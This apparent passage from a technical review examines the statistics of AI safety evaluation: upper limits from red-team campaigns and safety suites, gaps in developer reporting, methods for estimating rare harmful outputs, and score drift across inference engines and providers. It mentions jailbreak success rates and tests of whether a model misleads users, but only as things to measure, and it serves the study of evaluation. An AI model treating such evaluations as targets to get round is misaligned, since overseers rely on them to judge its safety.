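The calculation also applies to red-team campaigns, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability.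 According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### An audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight safety suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and all 520 of AdvBench 59% of the time. Bringing the chance of seeing no failures below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. If the failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

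The suites are less useful for comparing models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% on the smallest suite to 59% on the largest. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

Kaur's audit shows what suites of these sizes could detect at assumed failure rates. Kaur did not run any models, and the suites differ in the calculation only by size. Two of them don't count harmful answers. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

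### Related prompts and repeated answers

All these limits assume independent prompts, but prompts written from one template are usually correlated. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, reports Wilson intervals for its results and states the same independence assumption.

Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, which reduces the effective sample size to 274 and raises the rule-of-three upper limit from 0.57% to 1.1%. This correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each template has its own failure rate. That model gives a limit of 0.82%, so the rough correction can be too severe for a clean result. Both methods require the correlation, which has to be estimated from other models or an earlier pilot because every score in a clean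 result is the same.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to the share of prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The failure rate per response is more relevant to users, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

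According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. If the same was true of the other three, about 10 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.6%. The correlation between responses to the same prompt would then be about 0.5 and the design effect about 3. The 1,640 responses would give about as much precision as 550 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.33 percentage points instead of 0.19.

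### What research papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024, and found that 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Writers on AI evaluation often cite this figure as the share that ran statistical tests, but it also counts papers that reported error bars without running a test, so the share that ran tests may be lower. Twenty-nine experts classified the papers, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement across all the review's questions was only moderate.

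Reviews of narrower fields found similar gaps:

- Of 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), 57% reported results from a single run. Another 30% gave a mean and standard deviation over several runs but no formal test.
- In evaluations of AI hiring tools, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability.
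- *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tried to check 16 claims about models that developers had shrunk to save computing power. Four lacked a necessary number, such as the sample size or a baseline. Two of those four are among the most cited results in the field, and their main evidence is a chart from which nobody can extract exact numbers.

### What developers report

In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that included both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents included the correlation needed to interpret that result.

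Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers. Three gave a count, though each counted something different. In these tests of dangerous capabilities, the event of concern is a success:

| Developer and model | Result | 95% upper limit, if the units are independent |
|---|---|---|
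| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 26% of attempts at that task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks, with 30 attempts each | 53% of similar tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% of similar challenges |

The limits given by the exact formula depend heavily on whether the unit is an attempt or a task. Anthropic's result also includes 120 failed attempts, which limit the average success rate on those four tasks to 2.5% per attempt. That is fairly strong evidence about the four tasks, but the model might still be able to solve half of all similar ones.

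The claims Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm without giving the number of tests or its rounding rule. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. The selection rule favoured early documents with zero or near-zero counts, so the audit doesn't show how common these practices are. The developers may have published the missing numbers elsewhere.

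More recent publications are mixed. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users, and refers readers to the full system card for details. This approximate total is enough to calculate an upper limit. If one kind of misleading behaviour never occurred in 4,100 independent sessions, the limit on its rate would be about 0.07%. But for other tests, the page gives percentages such as 60.2% and 52.9% without intervals.

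*Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attackers breached 1 of 148 browser environments, or 0.68%. With extra safeguards, the reported rate was "0.00%", but the test can't support two decimal places of precision. The exact interval for the first result runs from 0.02% to 3.7%, and if the second test used the same 148 environments, its true rate could be as high as 2.0%. The two results therefore can't show whether the safeguards helped, though both are a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, which had a breach rate of 80%.

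The success rate of attacks also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In another test from the same card, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 4.8% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts.

Developers who draw error bars often don't make clear what the bars mean. According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most show one standard error on either side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. If two such bars of equal length just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Arawjo found that Scale AI's leaderboard labels its bars only as a "range", and that METR, an independent evaluator, was the only organisation to use clearly labelled 95% intervals. Anthropic described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within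 problems". That procedure keeps the set of problems fixed, so the bars would cover only variation between runs, not variation from the choice of problems.

### Which failures a clean result can rule out

For common failures, the arithmetic supports Kaur's view that critics who conclude safety benchmarks are close to worthless are overreacting. Zero failures on 250 independent prompts rule out failure rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, and zero failures on 2,100 rule out rates above 0.14%. These limits apply to requests like those in the suite. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives harmful advice in one of every 50 such requests can find out with a few hundred prompts.

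The same suites are unlikely to detect failures that occur once in 10,000 requests. A model with that failure rate would pass 2,100 prompts without a failure 81% of the time. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure would still be consistent with a rate as high as one in 33,000, or about 30 per million requests. That rate may be acceptable for rude replies but not for help with weapons. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, so evaluators concerned about such rare failures need methods beyond counting them.

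## Experiments on estimating rare failures

Counting failures becomes expensive as they become rarer. If a model fails with probability μ on each independent run, dividing the usual standard error after n runs by μ gives the relative standard error, which for small μ is close to

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(nμ)

The expected number of failures is nμ, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one in a billion would require about 10¹¹. Yet a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures to occur on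 their own.

### Sampling from an altered model

*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and q(y) the probability that an altered, failure-prone model gives it. Let f(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure rate is the total probability of its failing answers:

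μ = Σ p(y)·f(y) = Σ q(y) · [ p(y)/q(y) ] · f(y)

The last expression is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each failure has weight w = p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. The evaluator draws n answers from the altered model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can.

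Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 runs and the altered model fails half the time. Every failing answer is 5,000 times as probable under the altered model, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. A thousand runs of the altered model give about 500 failures, and the estimate is 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is 3.2%. Matching that precision with the original model would take ten million runs.

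Real weights are much less even, because small differences in token probabilities compound over an answer. If the original model gives each token of an answer a probability 10% higher than the altered model, the weight of a 100-token answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so a few such answers can make up most of the total.

The usual measure of this problem is an effective sample size for weighted draws. If n independent values each have variance σ², their weighted average Σwx/Σw has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to σ² divided by the effective sample size gives

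effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With equal weights, this is simply the number of draws. With 99 weights of 1 and one weight of 100, it is about 3.9.

According to a variance formula from Yang and colleagues, if the altered model fails with probability r, and each failure counts as e effective failures in the long run, the squared relative standard error with n samples is (1/(re) − 1)/n. A good altered model therefore needs a large product re. Making failures more frequent doesn't help if the weights become so uneven that e falls by a larger factor than r rises.

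### A healthy figure with a failure missing

An evaluator can calculate the effective sample size only from the weights in the sample. For example, a coding agent might destroy data in two ways. It deletes a folder in 1 run in 100,000 and overwrites a database in 9 runs in 100,000, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The altered model deletes the folder in half its runs but overwrites the database in only 1 run in 100,000, so each deleted folder has a weight of 0.00002 and each overwritten database has a weight of 9. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs with 500 deleted folders.

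| | No overwritten database (99% of the time) | One overwritten database (1% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| Error | 10 times too low | 90 times too high |
| Effective sample size | 500 of 500 failures | 1 of 501 failures |

The estimate is unbiased because occasional huge overestimates offset the usual underestimates. But nearly every run of this test will give an estimate ten times too low, with a perfect effective sample size and a relative standard error of 3.2%. In the long run, the effective sample size is only about 1/40,000 of the number of sampled failures.

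Another common check also fails. The weights of all the answers, including harmless ones, should average 1 because the original model's probabilities add up to 1. The missing failure lowers that average by only 0.00009, while chance moves it by about 0.03, so sampling can falsely appear to have converged even without a Markov chain. Yang and colleagues therefore use the effective sample size as a rough guide when they alter a model, and warn that it can stay high while a whole group of failures is missing.

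### Matching direct counts with fewer runs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They first sent each request 10,000 times to each of five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

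Some of that rise may come from errors by the model that graded the answers. If each request were run 10,000 times, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

They then drew 1,000 answers to each request from an altered version of each model. Most of the estimates were close to the rates from 10,000 direct runs. In separate tests of flattery and invented facts, 500 runs were enough to match 10,000. Based on these comparisons, they claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

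The comparison is weakest for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. A request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces one failure on average in 10,000 direct runs, and the exact 95% interval for a single failure runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no failures. Some estimates are far too low for the direct runs to check, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

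Grading errors can also distort the estimate more in a weighted sample. In the 1,000-run example with a true rate of 0.01%, harmless answers have a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by about 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the true rate.

Because their estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Some failure rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully about once in 8 million runs, but in 28% of runs for the worst of the 25 rewrites. Direct runs of the highest-scoring rewrites agreed with the estimates, so these shifts are not just an artefact of the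 weights.

If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average failure rate for this request would be at least 0.28/26, or 1.1%, whatever the other 25 rates are. Measuring the 1 in 8 million figure more precisely would therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of the risk from people who ask the question in their own words.

### A Markov chain of children's stories

Those experiments drew each answer independently. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead built Markov chains in which every state is a whole text, and applied the standard convergence checks to the chains. They work in physics, where similar chains help to simulate rare changes in molecules.

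Their model, TinyStories-8M, has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. It always started from the same 16 tokens, about a rhinoceros in a big forest, and added 100 more. They mainly wanted to know how often a model trained on simple stories writes something very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which increases with the length of words and sentences, and capped it at 15. A score of 1 suits a child of five or six, and a score of 14 suits a university student.

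To find hard stories, the program repeats these steps:

1. Cut the current story at a random point and keep the part before the cut.
2. Have the model write a new ending.
3. If the new story is at least as hard to read, accept it. If it is d points easier, accept it with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias towards hard stories. Otherwise keep the old story.
4. Record the current story, even if it is the same as before.

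With b = 0.1, for example, the program has a 61% chance of accepting a story that is five points easier. This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The model's token probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the new ending, so researchers can run the chain without seeing those probabilities, as long as they can make the model continue a given text.

Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at each of ten bias strengths, from weak to strong, so that it began each stage close to its new target. A separate set of chains searched for unusually easy stories, and the reported totals imply ten chains in each set. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain as burn-in, then calculated R-hat at each bias strength and dropped all samples from any strength where it was 1.1 or more. Their printed formula has no square root, so this cut-off corresponds to about 1.05 on the usual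 scale, between the old threshold of 1.1 and the newer 1.01. R-hat is a meaningful check here because, unlike questions of different difficulty, the chains in a set all have the same target distribution at a given bias strength.

The researchers then removed the bias with a method from computational chemistry, which divides each story's contribution by the factor by which all the biased chains together over-produce such stories. That factor includes an unknown total for each bias strength, and the method solves for all the totals at once so that they are consistent. This works only if neighbouring bias strengths produce overlapping ranges of scores, which they checked. They also added 200,000 direct samples.

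To estimate the error, they resampled whole chains with replacement 100 times, repeating the burn-in and the R-hat filter each time, and took 96% intervals from the spread of the results. These intervals may be too narrow when there are only ten groups, as with resampling whole conversations or templates.

Dorman and colleagues compared the result with 4.2 million direct samples. The chains produced about 8 million stories for roughly the same number of tokens, because each step rewrites only half a story on average. Direct sampling worked well at ordinary difficulty levels but found few or no stories in the tails. The chains gave estimates for densities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. The hardest "stories" often weren't complex prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model still gave it a high probability.

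They also compared estimates from the first half of each stage with those from the whole stage. The difference was small over most of the range, but in the far tails it was sometimes nearly as large as the estimate itself, so they consider those estimates reliable only to an order of magnitude. The difference was often about the half-width of the interval, which suggests that the chains had not fully settled and that the intervals left out part of the error. They conclude that longer chains would help more than additional ones, as Geyer argued in 1992.

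Strong biases caused a different problem. Some chains got stuck on one extreme story, because almost all new endings made the story easier to read and the program rejected them. R-hat can detect this if the chains get stuck at different scores. But it compares only scores, so chains that have explored very different sets of stories can still appear to agree.

More efficient calculations can reduce the random error. *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cut the variance of this estimator by a median of 12% by using the next-token probabilities that a model computes anyway, a saving equivalent to about 900,000 generated texts. A lower variance doesn't show that the chains reached every part of the tail, and the 4.2 million direct samples contained too few extreme stories to check this.

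### Testing the chain on events with known rates

Yang and colleagues built a test in which the right answers are known. Their basic event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a text that begins "Once upon a time". To measure the token's rate, they add up the probabilities the model assigns it at each step of an ordinary run, until the token appears or the text ends. A token can appear for the first time at only one position, so the average of these sums over many runs equals the token's rate. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. With about a million runs, they measured rates near one in a billion with a standard error of about 1%.

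They then tested the chain method on five such tokens, using ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters. The chains favoured texts in which the model gave the target token a higher probability. The last column of the table gives the results of Yang and colleagues' own method, importance sampling from an altered model.

| True rate | Estimate from chains | Estimate from importance sampling |
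|---|---|---|
| 620 in a million | 600 in a million | 620 in a million |
| 11 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 7.5 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| 0.12 in a million | 0 | 0.094 in a million |
| 0.014 in a million | 0 | 0.013 in a million |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens, even though they had 38% more computing time than importance sampling, by a count meant to favour them. Each chain took only 1,219 steps at each bias strength, compared with 40,000 in the original study, and nobody tuned the biases to each token. For the token with a rate of 11 in a million, the biases made it only about six times as common, and the estimate is based on fewer than ten texts. With the same sixfold increase, the next rarer token would be expected to appear about 1.3 times in the whole experiment, so finding none is unsurprising. The test shows that short,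 untuned chains fail at these rates. Longer chains with stronger biases might do better if they didn't get stuck.

Importance sampling did well on much rarer events. For 60 tokens with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 runs typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. These estimates are rough, but direct sampling with 128 runs would almost always find nothing. In 50-token texts, estimating rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million to within a factor of 10 took about 1,100 runs, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Altering the model takes a large fixed amount of computation, and including it reduced the advantage to a factor of about 950.

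For more common events, the fixed overhead can make importance sampling less efficient than direct sampling. Yang and colleagues also tested events in which three tokens had to appear in a given order. At a rate of 1 in 390, importance sampling needed about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. The two methods needed the same amount at a rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000, and at 1 in 800,000 direct sampling needed 35 times as much as importance sampling.

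### Whether a diagnostic could have given warning

Yang and colleagues warn that chains can miss an event even when R-hat is 1.1 or below. In their test, R-hat compares the scores that guide the chains, so the chains can have similar average probabilities for a token even if none of them ever generates it.

Calculating the diagnostics on the event itself would not help. If the token never appears, every recorded value is 0. The variances within and between chains are then also 0, so R-hat and the effective sample size are undefined. Resampling whole chains gives 0 every time, which produces an interval of zero width, and the first half of each chain gives the same estimate as the whole chain.

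A count of zero is a warning sign, but it sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. The test included 6,090 direct samples, and the rule of three puts the limit for that many at about 1 in 2,000. Even if all 128,000 texts had been independent draws from the original model, the limit would be about 1 in 43,000, more than ten times the highest of the three rates that the chains missed.

Testing the chains on an event with a known rate could have revealed the problem in advance. An evaluator could run them with the same settings on a token that appears about once in a million texts before using them to look for a harmful answer. If the chains never find the token, finding no harmful answers means little. Like the test Geyer proposed, this check uses information from outside the chain. Passing it would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a harmful answer may be much harder to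 reach than a single token.

### Two estimates from one batch

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) includes real cases of the missing-failure problem. It estimates how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. In one task, the model must write code that always takes the same time to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

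The model can be altered to different degrees, and the logarithm of its failure rate often follows a nearly straight line as the strength of the alteration, α, increases. ALE measures the failure rate at one strength where failures are common, then follows the line back to the original model. It also needs the slope of the line, which it gets from the same batch. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so

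slope of ln P(α) = Σ [ p_α(y)/P(α) ] × slope of ln p_α(y), summed over the failing answers

The term in square brackets is the probability of each answer among the failures. The slope is therefore the rate at which a failure's log probability changes with α, averaged over the failures in the batch. The evaluator can calculate this rate for each failure from token probabilities, without a second batch.

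If 12% of answers fail at a strength of 4 and the slope is 1.7, the estimate for the original model is 0.12 × e^(−4×1.7), or about 1.3 in 10,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by about a factor of two, so the method is sensitive to any bend in the line.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for whole functions from CWEval, a set of programming tasks with security tests. Each batch had 1,024 graded answers. Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Every direct measurement had at least five failures. With only five, the exact 95% interval for the direct measurement runs from about a third of the observed rate to 2.3 times it, so a factor of three is close to the best agreement one could expect where failures were fewest.

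The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate. Both estimates worked well on short expressions, where failures take a single form, but importance sampling was sometimes far off on whole functions. The table shows each estimate for four cases as a multiple of the direct measurement. The last column gives the share of the original model's failures whose exact program also appeared among the altered model's failures.

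| Direct failure rate | ALE extrapolation | Importance sampling | Share of failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

In the first case, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. Its 95% interval, 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct rate, excluded the direct rate because resampling the batch could not supply programs that were never in it. In the second, a single rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate far too high. These are the two outcomes of the database example. Extrapolation did better because it requires only that the line stay straight, not a sample of every failing program. Importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the altered model reproduced most of the failures.

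An evaluator can calculate the last column only with the direct measurements. Without them, comparing the two estimates still gives some warning, because they rely on different assumptions. A large gap, like the hundredfold difference in the first case, shows that at least one estimate is wrong. But a small gap doesn't show that either is right. In the third case the estimates differ by a factor of only 2.9 and both are far too low, while in the fourth they differ by a factor of 3.8 and importance sampling is nearly right.

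### Forecasting from a test set to deployment

All these methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt or task. A deployed model receives many different requests, and the most dangerous one may not be in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than were tested.

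Jones and colleagues give each test request a probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. According to *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, and fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n requests should be near the score that a share 1/n of requests exceed, so they forecast it by setting aψ + b equal to −ln n and solving for ψ.

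Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests fails with probability 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 fails with probability 1 in 10,000. −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1 for 10,000 requests, or a failure probability of 0.2%, and dividing once more gives 4.1 for 100,000 requests, or 1.7%. So even when every request in a test looks safe, the extrapolation can predict that a larger set will include a request that fails quite often.

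Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

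For most of these tests, p was the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate without repeated sampling. This probability is only a stand-in for the chance that an answer is harmful. Angell and colleagues replaced it with importance-sampling estimates of harm and found that a similar forecast worked on unseen rewrites of the StrongREJECT requests. However, they divided the rewrites at random, so versions of nearly every request were probably in both the set used to make the forecast and the set being predicted.

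The forecasts also assume that test requests and deployed requests are drawn independently from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because the same generator produced both sets. In real use, a type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 would be missing from a 1,000-request test 90% of the time but would appear about ten times in 100,000 deployed requests. If that type is unusually dangerous and the test misses it, the ten highest test scores will not reflect the danger. If those ten scores all come from rewrites of one question, the line fitted to them describes that question rather than the wider population.

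### Access, reach and ways to fail

The table compares the methods by the lowest rates at which someone has checked them against separate measurements.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rates checked | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Answers only | About 1 in 10,000 with a million runs | Finds no failures, which leaves only an upper limit |
| Markov chains (Dorman and colleagues) | The ability to continue a given text | About 1 in 100,000 for single tokens | Never reaches the failure, or gets stuck on one text |
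| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures that the altered model seldom produces |
| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in a billion for single tokens | Misses failures in the same way, and wastes computing time on common ones |
| ALE extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 | The line bends between the altered and original models |
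| Extreme value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | A failure probability for each test request | The worst of 90,000 requests, from tests of up to 1,000 | Deployed requests differ from the test, or the worst type is missing |

The methods that can estimate the lowest failure rates need access that developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. An evaluator who can only send requests is limited to direct sampling or, if the service will continue a partly written answer, to Markov chains. The chains also need a score that rises gradually as a text approaches the failure. Dorman and colleagues say that biasing towards a yes-or-no label such as "unsafe" does not work, and suggest counting suspicious words instead. However, a model can write an unsafe answer without any of those words, and a chain guided by the count would be unlikely to find it.

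## Whether the test samples the behaviour that matters

Someone who builds a Markov chain starts from a known target distribution and can prove, for example through detailed balance, that the chain leaves it unchanged. Evaluators have no such formula for how people will use a model. They choose prompts, software and settings, and the score converges to the model's average under those choices. The model's average in actual use may differ, and more runs of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

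### Identical requests on a busy server

The error formula for repeated runs assumes that every run has the same chance of success. Servers don't guarantee this, even at temperature zero. When Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at that setting, it got 80 different answers. The main cause is the changing batch size, which affects rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a server may regroup requests while it is still writing the answers, so the rounding can change partway through a run. This changes which token is chosen only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

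Code that fixes the order of the additions reduced the 80 answers to one, but it is slow. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. This slowdown may be why few services use such code.

Above temperature zero, rounding also changes the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This random variation doesn't invalidate the standard error. If a model's chance of success is 0.5 on a randomly chosen half of the runs and 0.7 on the rest, each run still has a 0.6 probability of success and the scores are independent. But the standard error can mislead when many runs share one condition. If the chance is 0.5 at night and 0.7 during the day, an evaluator who runs everything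 at night will get a precise estimate of 0.5.

Runs can also depend on earlier requests. To save time, servers store calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step agent tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token without reuse, but with it a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took a different path on 37.4% of tasks, or 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. In a separate test on mathematics questions, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in accuracy. Runs that reuse calculations are therefore not independent, but there is little sign that this biases scores.

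### The same weights on different software

The choice of software can have a much larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They kept the hardware, prompts and numerical precision the same, set the temperature to zero, and repeated each test with 12 seeds.

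DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with another engine, Ollama. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.00 for both, so an evaluator who used only one of the engines would have seen no Monte Carlo error. The two engines gave different answers to 27% of the problems. Even if all these differences affected the score, the gap would be at least 12 standard errors from zero, so it isn't explained by which problems happened to be in the test.

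That was the most extreme of 20 combinations of model and suite. The median gap between the best and worst engines was 3.3 points, and some of the smaller gaps may not carry over to new questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, 4 points is about eight questions. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that users can correct. Vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also depended on the engine, varying by 8.9 points for the same DeepSeek model. Pape and colleagues searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely name the engine they used.

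Users of a company's service usually can't choose the engine. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other ways providers of the same open-weight model can differ, including how much they compress the weights and which safety filters they add.

### Changes under one model name

A provider can also change its service without changing the model's name. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large, abrupt shifts.

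They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models. At that average rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing within a month and a 58% chance within a year. The rate varied by provider, from nine changes on Fireworks' 14 endpoints to none on OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed a specific change, and a shift in token probabilities doesn't necessarily alter an evaluation score.

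To check for changes in behaviour, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent the same 5,400 requests to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. Each request asked how much to invest in a startup, with the same pitch but different founders. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A third test five weeks later gave 0.38 and 0.07, much closer to the second test than to the first.

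A joint test of nine such effects gave p = 0.005. Four of the nine changed significantly when Facchini treated each request as a separate observation, but none did after correction for multiple tests when the unit was one of the 36 founder names. The request-level analysis is enough to judge whether GPT-4.1 changed on these exact prompts, because the names were the same both times. The name-level analysis concerns whether the change would extend to other names.

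The first analysis also assumes that requests sent on the same day don't share some temporary condition. Facchini's result for Claude Fable 5.1 casts doubt on this, because the elite-university advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks and that change survived the stricter test. With so few dates, the data can't separate a lasting change in GPT-4.1 from ordinary variation between days. Facchini also has no server record confirming which model answered in 2025.

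### Comparing suite runs across dates and providers

An evaluator can look for such changes by repeating the suite. R-hat across suite runs is too insensitive, but the *permutation test* that Chauvin and colleagues use for token probabilities also works for scores:

1. Run every question several times on each of two dates, or with each of two providers.
2. Calculate the difference between the two average scores on each question, ignore its sign, and average over questions.
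3. Shuffle the date labels among the runs of each question and repeat the calculation. Do this several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary and the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. Because the test ignores the signs, it can detect a change that makes some questions easier and others harder but leaves the average score unchanged.

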